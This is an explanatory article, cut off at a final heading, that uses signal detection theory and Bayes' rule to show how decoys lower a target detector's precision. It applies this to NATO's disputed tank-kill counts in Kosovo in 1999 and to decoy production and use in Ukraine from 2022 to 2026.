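# How decoys and false-alarm flooding change the value of target detection

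## How the share of fake targets changes what a detector's report is worth

Target detection is the military task of picking out the objects worth attacking from everything a sensor registers, such as a tank on a hillside, a launcher in a wood or a warhead among fragments. The detector may be a radar, an image classifier or a soldier with binoculars. An enemy can defeat the detector by hiding real targets or by adding decoys, which are objects placed or flown to be mistaken for them. Armies have long used decoys and still use them at scale, including in Ukraine. Most scenes also contain clutter, meaning objects that resemble targets by accident, such as wrecks, debris and civilian vehicles.

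Signal detection theory, the mathematics of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, can describe the effect of these extra objects. *Statistical Decision Theory* places its beginnings at MIT and the University of Michigan in the early 1950s, where researchers applied the theory to both human observers and engineered systems. Doctors, baggage screeners and network engineers now use the same mathematics. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) includes among its examples whether a patient has cancer and whether an approaching plane intends to attack a ship. Much of the measured evidence comes from civilian fields, where nobody adds healthy patients to a clinic to discredit a test. This matters when applying the evidence to war, because an enemy adds decoys to discredit the detector.

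### Precision and prevalence

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of real targets that it reports as targets, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. A commander who receives a report most wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the detector's precision, the share of its target reports that are correct. Precision depends on both rates and on prevalence, the share of real targets among all the objects the detector judges.

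For example, a detector might have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the enemy might add fakes to a scene with 100 real targets.

| Real targets | Fakes | Prevalence | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90% |

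The detector's per-input accuracy, the chance of a correct verdict on an object of a given kind, is the same in every row. It correctly identifies nine in ten real targets and nine in ten fakes. Yet a report is worth acting on in the top row, has an even chance of being correct in the middle row, and is nearly worthless in the bottom row.

These rows are familiar in other fields. The middle row is the "10-90-50 Rule" described in *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues, 2018). When 10% of patients have the disease and the test is 90% accurate on both sick and healthy people, 50% of the positive results are false alarms. *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* also discusses a real food allergy test that catches 97% of cases and clears 92% of healthy people. With an estimated 6% of the UK population affected, 56% of its positives would be false. The bottom row appears in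 *Intrusion Detection*, a computer security lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, where 1% of network traffic is hostile and about 92% of alarms are wrong.

Overall accuracy, the last column, is a poor guide to what a report is worth. It stays at 90% here only because the example detector has the same error rate on real and fake objects. In general, it is the average of the detector's accuracy on real objects and its accuracy on fakes, weighted by the share of each, so it approaches the accuracy on fakes as their share grows. Provost and Fawcett give an extreme example in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, where a rule that never reports anything is 99.9% accurate because negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1.

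Few people have measured the effect outside a worked example, because whoever receives the reports usually cannot tell afterwards which were false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could check their detector's reports against official records. The detector looks for the times of economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures prices for sudden moves. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates. Precision was 100% on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was real, 91% on the first Fridays of each month, where 82% were real, and 18.3% on a broad run of business days, where about 10% were real. For the business days, the precision formula gave 17.7%, while averaging the other two results would have given about 95%.

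That is a good check on the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence for Huang and colleagues' further claim that a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates carry over from one setting to another while its precision does not. They calculated precision using each set's own true-positive rate, and by their counts the detector caught 90% of the real announcements on the Federal Reserve calendar but only about two thirds of those on the other dates.

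### Bayes' rule in odds form

The table follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds that a report is right = (true-positive rate / false-positive rate) × (real / fake)

The left-hand bracket depends on the detector and equals 9 in the example. The right-hand bracket is the ratio of real to fake objects in the scene, which the enemy can change by adding decoys. With equal numbers of real and fake objects, the odds that a report is right are 9 to 1, a precision of 90%. With nine fakes per real target, the odds are 9 × 1/9, or even, and half the reports are right. With 99 fakes per real target, the odds are 1 to 11, and one report in twelve is right.

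If the enemy multiplies the number of fakes by nine, the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate must also rise ninefold to keep precision the same. Raising the true-positive rate can contribute little. With 900 fakes, a detector that caught all 100 real targets, with everything else unchanged, would raise precision only from 50% to 53%. Nearly all the improvement must come from the false-positive rate, which would have to fall from 10% to about 1.1% with 900 fakes, and to about 0.1% with 9,900.

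Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a harsher version. He assumed a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 stem from break-ins. Even a detector that misses no break-in needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, the share of true alarms falls to about 58%. A higher false-positive rate lowers it much more. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even if the detector misses no break-in.

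Precision falls faster as prevalence drops. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) locates the sharpest bend in the curve, below which precision falls steeply. For the example detector, the bend is at a prevalence of 25%, or three fakes per real target, where precision is 75%. Decoys help the enemy well before there are three per vehicle, because the bend comes from plotting precision against prevalence, while the enemy pays for each decoy. The early decoys reduce precision the most. The first hundred lower it by ten points, the next hundred by eight, and the hundred after the nine-hundredth by less than three.

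### The threshold and the ROC curve

So far the detector's detection and false-alarm rates have been fixed. In practice the defender can trade one against the other, because most detectors score each object on how much it resembles a target and report it only if the score exceeds a threshold.

*Signal Detection Theory*, Landy's chapter for a Cambridge handbook of research methods, sets out the standard model. It has two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width along the scale of scores. One shows how often fakes receive each score, and the other, further to the right, shows the same for real targets. The curves overlap because some fakes look convincing and some real tanks are half hidden under trees. The distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, called d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the detector can tell real targets from fakes. A detector that flags 90% of real targets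 and 10% of fakes has a d′ of 2.56 and a threshold halfway between the peaks.

Moving the threshold to the right makes the detector stricter, so fewer fakes and fewer real targets pass. Moving it to the left lets more of both through. Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with breast-cancer screening. A strict threshold might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and raise false alarms for 20 of every 100 healthy women, while a lenient one might catch 95 and raise false alarms for 50. Whether finding 15 more cancers justifies 30 more false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the scores don't measure.

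The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true-positive rate (vertical axis) against its false-positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold varies. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called the operating point. At the lower left corner, the threshold is so strict that the detector reports nothing, and at the upper right corner it reports every object. The curve for a useful detector climbs steeply at first and then flattens, bowing towards the upper left corner, where a perfect detector would report every real target and nothing else. A detector that guesses at random follows the straight diagonal.

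Neither axis of the ROC graph measures the number of fakes. If an enemy adds more decoys of a familiar kind, the curve and the operating point stay the same, so a defender who looks only at the graph will see no change.

### Where the threshold should go

The extra decoys do change which point on the curve the defender should choose. The rule for choosing it comes from weighing gains against losses at a single score.

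Suppose the defender fires once at every reported object. Among all the objects that receive some particular score, a certain number are real and a certain number fake. The number of real ones is in proportion to the number of real targets in the scene times the height of the real-target curve at that score, and the number of fakes likewise follows from the count of fakes and the height of their curve. Each real target hit brings the defender some value, and each shot at a fake costs something. Firing at objects with that score pays if

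real × height of real curve × value of a real hit > fake × height of fake curve × cost of a wasted shot

The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier that score is for a real target than for a fake. Dividing through gives the rule for the best threshold. Report an object as a target when

likelihood ratio > (fake / real) × (cost of a wasted shot / value of a real hit)

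Landy derives the same rule for an ideal observer, and Provost and Fawcett derive it geometrically. The slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the matching threshold, so the best operating point is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule. When there are more fakes, the best slope is steeper, which means a stricter threshold and a point further down and to the left on the curve. Weighting misses more heavily has the opposite effect. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, negatives outnumber positives by five to one, but a miss is weighted 25 times as heavily as a false positive. The best slope is then one fifth, so the detector should be lenient even though most cases are negative.

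In the earlier scene, there are nine fakes per real target. If a wasted shot does as much harm as a real hit does good, the best threshold is the score that a real target is nine times as likely as a fake to produce. In Landy's model, this raises the threshold from 1.28 to 2.14 standard deviations above the peak of the fakes' score distribution. The false-positive rate drops from 10% to 1.6%, and the false alarms from 90 to about 15. Precision recovers from 50% to about 82%, but the detector now reports only about 66 of the 100 real targets, down from 90.

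The defender therefore loses either way. The old threshold wastes half of all shots on fakes, and the new one lets 24 more real targets escape. The loss can be measured by a score that adds one for each real target hit and subtracts one for each shot at a fake. With 100 fakes the score was 80. With 900 fakes it falls to zero at the old threshold, the same as not firing, and resetting the threshold brings it back to 52. With 9,900 fakes the old threshold would score minus 900 and the best one scores 20, from hitting about 30 real targets and 10 fakes. Precision in that last case is 74%, even though 70 of the 100 real targets are never reported, so precision alone is a poor measure once the defender has adjusted the threshold. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. At 900 fakes, the stricter threshold raises it from 90% to 95% while letting more real targets escape.

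These figures assume that the defender knows the ratio of fakes to real targets, which the enemy will not disclose. They also assume that the two bell curves have the right shape. Landy notes that when one curve is wider than the other, they cross twice, and a single threshold is no longer the best rule. A strict threshold works against decoys because hardly any of them score at the far end of the fakes' curve. But if even 3% of 900 fakes are good enough to score that high, they produce 27 false alarms at any reasonably strict threshold. A trial with a few dozen decoys would barely detect such a minority.

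### Number and likeness

An enemy can change how many fakes there are and how closely they resemble real targets. Adding more of the same fakes does not change the detector's per-input accuracy, provided it judges each object on its own. But a new type of decoy with the right heat signature, or with a radar echo like the real vehicle's, can fool the detector more often and so raise the false-positive rate at any given threshold.

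At a fixed threshold, adding more fakes and making them more convincing are interchangeable, because precision depends on the fakes only through the number of false alarms, which is the number of fakes times the false-positive rate. Each row below gives 90 false alarms and 90 correct reports. The last two columns show the results after the defender resets the threshold by the rule above, counting a false alarm and a missed target as equally bad. The better decoys have a score curve of the same width, but closer to the real targets' curve.

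| Fakes among 100 real targets | False-positive rate, old threshold | Precision, old threshold | Overall accuracy, old threshold | Real targets reported after re-setting | Precision after re-setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 66 | 82% |
| 225 | 40% | 50% | 69% | 59 | 73% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 50% | no best threshold | 50% |

Against a defender who adjusts the threshold, realistic fakes are more effective than numerous ones. Nine hundred poor fakes dilute the reports, but they generally score lower than real targets, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the fakes than of the real targets. The hundred fakes in the bottom row score exactly as real targets do, so the two bell curves coincide, the ROC curve lies on the diagonal, and a report is equally likely to be real or fake at every threshold. The defender can then only shoot at everything, shoot at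 nothing, or look for a different sensor.

A defender is more likely to notice that decoys have improved than that there are more of them. Testing a captured decoy of the improved kind will show that it fools the detector nine times in ten, but testing a single object can't show that the number of old decoys has risen from 100 to 900.

Real scenes mix several kinds of fake, so the false-positive rate depends on the mix as well as on the detector. Suppose half the decoys are an old type that the detector reports as targets 10% of the time, and half are a new type that it reports as targets 40% of the time. The false-positive rate for the scene is 25%. If the enemy then sends out only the new type, the rate rises to 40%, although the detector is as good at judging each type as before. Because a single false-positive rate is an average over the fakes the enemy fielded when it was measured, it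 is safer to keep a separate rate for each kind.

### What each mistake costs

The threshold rule assigns the same loss to every wasted shot, but in the field the loss depends on what the shot hits. A missile that hits a decoy cannot be used on something else, and the launch may also have revealed the shooter's position, which is sometimes the decoy's purpose. The loss is about the same when a missile hits a burnt-out wreck, though no enemy planned it. A missile that hits a civilian lorry kills people. Civilian vehicles count as clutter in the statistics because they resemble targets by accident, as wrecks do, but the rule needs a separate loss value for hitting them.

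The rule can handle different kinds of object if each enters the right-hand side with its own number, score curve and penalty for a mistaken strike. Suppose that ten of the 900 fakes are civilian vehicles, that the detector scores them as it scores decoys, and that the defender considers striking one as bad as wasting a hundred missiles. Those ten vehicles then count for more than the other 890 fakes together, and they raise the required likelihood ratio from 9 to about 19, as adding 990 decoys would. The number of real targets reported falls from 66 to about 55.

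Many people will object to weighing civilians against missiles, and the laws of war do not treat the matter as a simple exchange. Provost and Fawcett describe an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which sets a maximum false-positive rate and selects the highest true-positive rate within that limit. With a cap of 1% on civilian vehicles, the example detector could report about 59 of the 100 real targets, regardless of how many decoys stood among them. The number of victims could still rise with the number of civilian vehicles, since the cap would allow ten false reports for every thousand.

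Military analysts commonly assess decoys in the narrow sense by the cost-exchange ratio: what the defender spends on a decoy divided by what the decoy cost. If a missile costs $100,000 and a decoy $5,000, the ratio is 20 for a decoy that draws a missile. Most decoys in the example draw nothing, so this figure overstates their value. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the defender spends an average of $10,000 for each decoy in the field, and the ratio is 2. At the stricter threshold, where the rate is 1.6%, the average is about $1,600 and the ratio about 0.3, so the defender appears to be winning the exchange. But the stricter threshold also raises the number of real targets that go unreported from 10 to 34, and the cost-exchange ratio does not include those.

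## Decoy vehicles in Kosovo and the count of destroyed tanks, 1999

The threshold rule depends on the ratio of fakes to real targets, which the enemy keeps secret. The side that fires can try to estimate this ratio through damage assessment, which means judging after each strike what the weapon hit and whether the target was real. Damage assessment in Kosovo in 1999 was so poor that people still dispute whether NATO aircraft knocked out a couple of dozen tanks or nearly a hundred.

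In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end its violence against Kosovar Albanians and make it withdraw its troops from Kosovo, then a province of Serbia within Yugoslavia. In this case the attacker had to detect the targets, and because NATO sent no ground forces into combat, its pilots had to find tanks, armoured personnel carriers and guns largely from the air.

### What pilots could see

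Yugoslav troops made mock tanks out of wood and draped them with plastic sheeting, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). They angled the chimneys of wood-burning stoves to look like gun barrels, and put containers of water inside some decoys so the sun would warm them to a vehicle's temperature. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* described fake guns and painted roads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) quotes and disputes a Times of London headline that also reported dummy bridges.

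The pilots had a poor view of the ground. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10, a ground-attack aircraft. He stayed more than 10,000 feet (3 km) above the ground to avoid anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-launched missiles. He searched through binoculars and plotted targets on paper maps, because the A-10 did not yet have satellite navigation or a targeting camera. Flying lower gave him a closer view but less time to look, because he had to keep turning to avoid fire.

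Bad weather also made targets harder to find. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Army, found that cloud covered at least half the sky 72% of the time and that only 21 of the campaign's 78 days had good weather overall. NATO also had too few aircraft to stay over Kosovo for more than a few hours a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). NATO's rules required pilots to identify a target positively before attacking, to protect refugees on the same roads.

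Even so, pilots did not try very hard to tell decoys from tanks. Haun explains that they usually struck whatever they found, because targets were rare and bombs plentiful. Wasting some bombs was better than letting a real tank escape. This is consistent with the threshold rule, which favors striking when a wasted shot matters little. Haun adds that a target that disappeared when struck was probably a decoy.

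### The counts

During the bombing, a NATO spokesman said that aircraft had struck 312 tanks, guns and carriers, about a third of the heavy forces in Kosovo, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. On 23 May, President Clinton said that the bombing had damaged or destroyed a third of the 1,100 armoured vehicles there, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Later counts differ widely.

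| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured carriers | Guns and mortars | Decoys acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | no figure |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | no figure |
| Wrecks found by NATO's survey team, July 1999 | 26 | 18 | 20 | no figure |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | 25, of which 9 mock tanks |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | "hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys" |

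The Pentagon issued its figures on 10 June, as the bombing ended. Nardulli and colleagues note that the briefing slide did not show whether the vehicles were destroyed, damaged or only attacked. The defence secretary, William Cohen, described them as destroyed.

For the September assessment, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had about 200 people spend nine weeks reviewing 1,955 mission reports in which pilots claimed a hit. They accepted a claim if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a photograph taken after the strike, an informant or an airborne controller. This eliminated nearly half the claims. To avoid counting one vehicle twice, they logged a hit within two nautical miles of another as a repeat. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rebecca Grant, who had worked on the campaign's analysis as a consultant to the Air Force, calls this the most careful review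 of strike data in the history of air warfare.

The assessment counted "successful strikes" rather than destroyed tanks. Nardulli and colleagues define a successful strike as a weapon delivered on what appeared to be a valid target, so hitting a good decoy counts as one.

The survey team's 35 members visited 429 locations in July, between four weeks and three months after the strikes, mainly to study how well the weapons had worked. They could count only the wrecks that were still there, and found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. Newsweek obtained a draft of their findings, reported the 14 tanks and accused the Air Force of suppressing the document. NATO's figure of 93 tanks included self-propelled guns, so it should be compared with the team's combined total of 26.

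The Independent published NATO's breakdown of its 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The team had confirmed 26 on the ground, and other sources supported another 67. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, nine had hit decoys and 60 were impossible to confirm.

### The missing wrecks

NATO explained the gap between 93 and 26 by saying that the Yugoslavs had towed damaged vehicles away, as armies normally do. Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the Yugoslavs moved many vehicles. The survey team found no drag marks, the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters in Kosovo, and anyone towing a wreck would have been exposed to air attack. Grant puts the number of transporters at about a hundred, though she is describing the withdrawal, after the air attacks had ended.

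Haun gives NATO's explanation some support. In 2010 he went back to six places he had bombed. At one, villagers described the self-propelled gun he had hit and said that other damaged vehicles had been towed away, some by NATO peacekeepers after the war. Of the vehicles and guns he attacked, he believes the Yugoslavs abandoned only those he hit in the last days. But he could not safely visit sites away from the main roads, where the Yugoslavs had put many of their decoys.

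Yugoslavia also had to declare its weapons under a regional arms-control agreement. In January 2000 it listed nine fewer tanks, 20 fewer carriers, and 15 fewer guns and mortars than a year earlier. These figures cannot be a straightforward record of losses, because the survey team had found 14 wrecked tanks and a Yugoslav general had admitted to losing 13.

John Barry of Newsweek and Stephen Aubin, who had defended the Air Force in Air Force Magazine, continued the argument over NATO's method in the magazine's *Letters* (2000). Both accepted that 55% of the validated strikes had only one source besides the pilot. According to Barry, that source was a satellite that had detected the flash of a bomb in just over 40% of those cases. If so, more than a fifth of all validated strikes rested on a pilot's report and a flash. Aubin replied that the second source in these cases was strong enough to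 remove all doubt, but he did not explain how a flash could show what the bomb had hit.

Barry and Aubin also disagreed about the weapons. Barry wrote that NATO had used 956 munitions, only 40 of them guided, for the 181 claimed tank hits. Aubin wrote that the Air Force credited guided weapons with 81.7% of the tank kills. That would be 76 of the 93 kills, or nearly two tanks for each of Barry's 40 guided weapons, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different set of strikes.

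The count of guns is even less reliable. According to Barry, pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, while NATO's analysis centre thought they had struck 341 at most. The survey team left the positions out because nobody could confirm that they had contained any guns, but the September assessment still gave a figure of 389.

### How a tally of kills inflates

Damage assessment is itself a kind of detector, applied to objects after a strike, and it too has a true-positive and a false-positive rate.

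Suppose pilots attack 100 objects they take for tanks, and every bomb hits. Forty attacks are on tanks and 60 are on decoys, so the pilots' precision is 40%. Ten of the 40 attacks on tanks hit ones that were already wrecked, so the attacks destroy 30 tanks. The assessors confirm a kill after 90% of the attacks on tanks and 60% of those on decoys. In a second period, the enemy puts out more decoys.

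| | Attacks on tanks | Attacks on decoys | Tanks destroyed | Kills tallied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 40 | 60 | 30 | 36 + 36 = 72 |
| Second period | 20 | 80 | 15 | 18 + 48 = 66 |

In the first period the attacker counts 72 destroyed tanks, 2.4 times the real number of 30. Leaving out repeated attacks would lower the count only to 63, because most of the excess comes from decoys. If the enemy began with 300 tanks, the attacker believes 228 remain when 270 do.

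In the second period, the attacker destroyed half as many tanks, but the tally dropped by only 8%. It would not have dropped at all if the assessors confirmed hits on tanks and decoys equally often. An attacker who uses the tally to estimate precision will get 72% and then 66%, when the true figures were 40% and then 20%. He therefore sees no reason to raise his threshold or look for a better sensor. If the enemy keeps replacing the decoys, the tally can eventually exceed the number of vehicles the enemy ever had, as Russian claims of launchers destroyed in Ukraine later did.

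A second source helps only if it responds differently to tanks and decoys. A bomb makes much the same flash over a decoy as over a tank, so the flash has a likelihood ratio of about one and barely changes the odds that a real tank was destroyed. A close photograph of the wreckage could distinguish the two much better, but only if someone takes it before the wreckage is moved.

NATO could learn little about its precision from its own breakdown. Excluding duplicates, pilots claimed 162 hits on tanks. At least 26 of these involved real vehicles, whose wrecks were found, and at least nine involved decoys. The pilots' precision was therefore between 16%, if all the other claims were mistaken, and 94%, if none were. Accepting all 67 of the claims backed by other sources raises the lower figure to 57%, but the flash may have been the only evidence for some of those.

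The wide range also makes it hard to interpret the tally's rise during the campaign. By 30 April NATO had validated strikes on only 11 tanks. In the second half of May it validated an average of 18 strikes a day on vehicles and guns of all kinds, and in June about 28. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the rise to better weather, more aircraft and pilots who had come to know the ground. These probably helped, but Haun saw decoys multiply as the war went on, and more decoys would also have raised the tally. Late in the campaign, B-52 bombers struck Yugoslav troops near Mount Pastrik, and a pilot reported quite a few vehicles destroyed. The survey team searched the area thoroughly and found no destroyed equipment or fragments of it.

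A single pilot could be misled in the same way. On 12 May Haun bombed a barn with tank tracks leading into it and saw yellowish-green smoke. The day before, his squadron had seen the same smoke from another building it strafed, and had reported secondary explosions. Haun counted the barn as a success for eleven years, until he returned and the owner's family told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack and that he had burned their tractor, their car and 60 sheep. The barn was not a decoy, but he could not have discovered his mistake from the air.

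### Whether the tally matters

The Irish Times quoted Newsweek's conclusion that the campaign against the Yugoslav army in Kosovo had been "largely ineffective". Kozaryn's *Allied Force Chief Cites Success* reports that Clark had warned against "battle damage bean counting" during the bombing. To him, the important point was that the Yugoslav forces were hiding in villages and forests and could not operate. Haun agrees that counting tanks is a poor test. An army that fears air attack will hide its tanks, so few kills may mean that the threat is working.

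But the army kept operating while its tanks were hidden. Haun watched Yugoslav soldiers drive civilian cars, which he was not allowed to attack, from village to village to expel the inhabitants. Nardulli and colleagues report that Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting. Clark's argument therefore holds much better for heavy weapons than for the army as a whole. Haun judged that the losses did not make Yugoslavia withdraw, though Grant thinks they contributed.

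It is harder to say how much of this was due to decoys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* lists as a myth the claim that pilots mostly hit decoys. NATO's figure of 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes appears to support the magazine, but it covers only the decoys that assessors recognised. Nardulli and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to cloud, terrain, slow decisions and the lack of a ground force to make the Yugoslavs bring their tanks into the open. All of these would have protected the tanks even without decoys.

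NATO also had enough bombs to keep striking despite its mistakes. Haun expects decoys to matter more when an air force depends on a limited stock of expensive guided weapons.

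## Mock launchers and inflatable vehicles in Ukraine, 2022–2026

Haun's point about limited stocks of guided weapons fits Russia in 2022. American officials believed that Russia was running low on precision-guided missiles and that export controls on microchips made it harder to build more. Ukraine set out wooden copies of its best rocket launcher to draw Russian missiles.

### The wooden launchers of 2022

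Ukraine built decoy copies of HIMARS, an American lorry-mounted launcher that let its forces hit ammunition depots and command posts up to 50 miles (80 km) away. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Russian drones filmed what looked like a launcher and sent its location to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at it. A senior Ukrainian official said that the decoys drew at least ten Kalibrs after a few weeks in the field, and that Ukraine then expanded production. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* cites prices of between $1 million and $6.5 million for a Kalibr, so ten would have cost $10 million to $65 million.

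The month before, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had ordered his generals to make destroying such launchers a priority. His order probably made the decoys more effective, because under the threshold rule, weaker evidence is enough to justify firing when a real hit is more valuable.

The figure of ten missiles comes from one unnamed Ukrainian official, whose side built the decoys. The Pentagon said that 16 HIMARS had been sent and all were accounted for, but the Post could not check how many still worked. The claims of destroyed launchers came from Russia's defence ministry. An American diplomat said the Russians had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

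If he was right, the Russian tally was too high, but that does not show how much of the excess came from decoys. Russia's ministry had a habit of embellishing results, and crews may have reported one strike twice. They may also have mistaken the M270 for HIMARS, since other countries had sent Ukraine this tracked launcher, which does the same job. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, thought Russian forces might well be counting hits on decoys as hits on HIMARS.

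The same problem affects claims about Patriot, Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American officers, notes that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. The paper takes this as proof that the decoys work, but ten "systems" need not mean ten batteries, because each battery has a radar and several launchers. The Russians may also have invented some of the kills.

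Individual strikes offer better evidence. On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit a full-scale model of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that independent analysts and the Russian unit both confirmed it was a decoy. Such agreement is rare, but it doesn't establish whether the crew knew before the drone struck.

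Kyiv Post reported a Czech blogger's account, based on Russian claims, of a missile strike in August 2024. By this account, Russian forces saw an M270 fire its rockets and drive off, then lost sight of it. A drone later found what looked like the same launcher among trees a few kilometres from Chervona Dibrova, in Ukraine's Sumy region, and an Iskander-M ballistic missile destroyed it. The blogger identified the target as an inflatable. If so, the sight of the real launcher did much to make the decoy convincing, because it raised the odds that any similar shape was real.

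### Growth in production

Metinvest, Ukraine's largest steelmaker, began making decoys in February 2022 to protect one of its plants as Russian troops approached. Staff built the first ones from boxes, plastic and rubbish. The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023) reports that Metinvest had since supplied the army with more than 250 decoys and could make 10 to 15 a month. A copy of the Soviet D-20 howitzer took four days to build, one of the American M777 howitzer took two weeks, and the most complicated radar took a month.

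The company's figures are hard to reconcile. In the same month, its spokesman told Bell, Tarasova and Bairin (*True to life but without the price tag*) that the Russians had destroyed "many hundreds" of its decoys. That seems too many to fit the figure of 250, unless the company counted repaired decoys again each time they were hit. Crews can haul the newer metal frames away for repair, according to a Telegraph report carried by NZ Herald.

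Metinvest redesigns any decoy model that stands too long without attracting fire. It knows how many decoys it has delivered, and the army brings back wreckage after each hit, so it can estimate how often the Russians mistake each design for a real weapon. The estimate is rough, since a decoy may also survive because no drone flew over it. The Russians cannot make the same estimate, because they do not know how many decoys they have correctly ignored.

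Volunteers make many of the other decoys. According to Ukrainska Pravda, a group in western Ukraine sent the front up to 200 mock Stugna anti-tank missile launchers. Each cost $78 to $104 at first and about $26 later. According to BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*, the group Na Chasi has supplied about 160 mock M777 howitzers, which two people can assemble in three minutes without tools. Another group, Reaktyvna Poshta, makes plywood M777s for $500 to $600 each.

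Foreign makers sell more expensive models. The Czech company Inflatech was making up to 50 inflatables a month in March 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inflatable tanks and missiles* (2023). VOA's *Czech Company Sees Boom in Market for Fake Tanks, HIMARS* (2023) puts their price at $10,000 to $100,000. Inflatech would not say whether Ukraine had any, but two months later Fiorenza (2023) learned at an arms fair that inflatable Leopard 2 tanks were going there. By 2025 Britain was also sending Ukraine flat-packed copies of air-defence systems and tanks. According to Kostina's *UK sends Ikea-style mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (2025), a British officer said the copies helped make the number of systems look greater because Britain had not given Ukraine very many real ones.

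Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, suggested to Ukrainska Pravda that an ally might one day deliver each real HIMARS with three dummies and a manual. The prevalence would then be 25%, and three in four of the example detector's alarms would be correct. If the dummies fooled the detector 90% of the time, only one in four would be correct.

A decoy maker told Ukrainska Pravda that careless use of decoys can be harmful, because it leads the Russians to scout more thoroughly before firing. Better scouting would also help them find the real guns.

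### Russian decoys and the customs figure

Russia's army was buying inflatables long before the invasion. Rusbal, a Moscow-region company founded in 1993, also made bouncy castles, but the army was its main customer when AFP visited its workshop for a report in the Taipei Times (2011). Victor Talanov was the plant's director at the time. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* credits a man of the same name with designing an inflatable M270 that a Russian drone attacked in Ukraine.

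Some Russian decoys are easy to recognise. Sandboxx's *Inflatable tanks and artillery* describes Ukrainian drone footage, apparently from the Zaporizhzhia region, of decoy T-72 tanks parked under branches. Their turrets and hulls had puffy, rounded edges.

In November 2026 The Telegraph reported that Chinese companies were supplying Russia with cheaper inflatables. One of them, Gauss, advertises tanks, aircraft, missile launchers and hangars, some with simulated heat and radio signals. Some aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, according to TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*. Gauss also claims to have tested its products in combat. Știrile ProTV's *Rusia cumpără „momeli gonflabile” pentru a păcăli armata ucraineană* repeats another sales claim, from a woman who often appears in the company's advertisements, that a customer ordered 500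 tank-shaped bouncy castles.

The Telegraph also found that Russia had imported at least $121.8 million of goods from China under the customs code that covers inflatable decoys. The code also covers camping equipment, sports goods and, as Digi24's *De ce importă Rusia tancuri și avioane de luptă gonflabile din China* notes, inflatable swimming pools, so the total is not what Russia spent on decoys. Știrile ProTV nevertheless reported the same total, converted to roubles, as imports of decoys worth up to 10 billion roubles.

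Nobody can calculate the number of decoys without knowing their share of the total. At $500 each, 1% of the total would buy about 2,400 decoys and half would buy about 120,000. The only figure for decoys alone is far smaller and older. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* cites Russian media reports that Russia spent at least 48 million roubles (about $600,000) on them in 2021. Even with a reliable purchase figure, a Ukrainian drone pilot could not work out the prevalence of decoys in his sector, because it depends on how many decoys are inflated there on a given day and how many real vehicles are there too.

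### What a decoy has to draw

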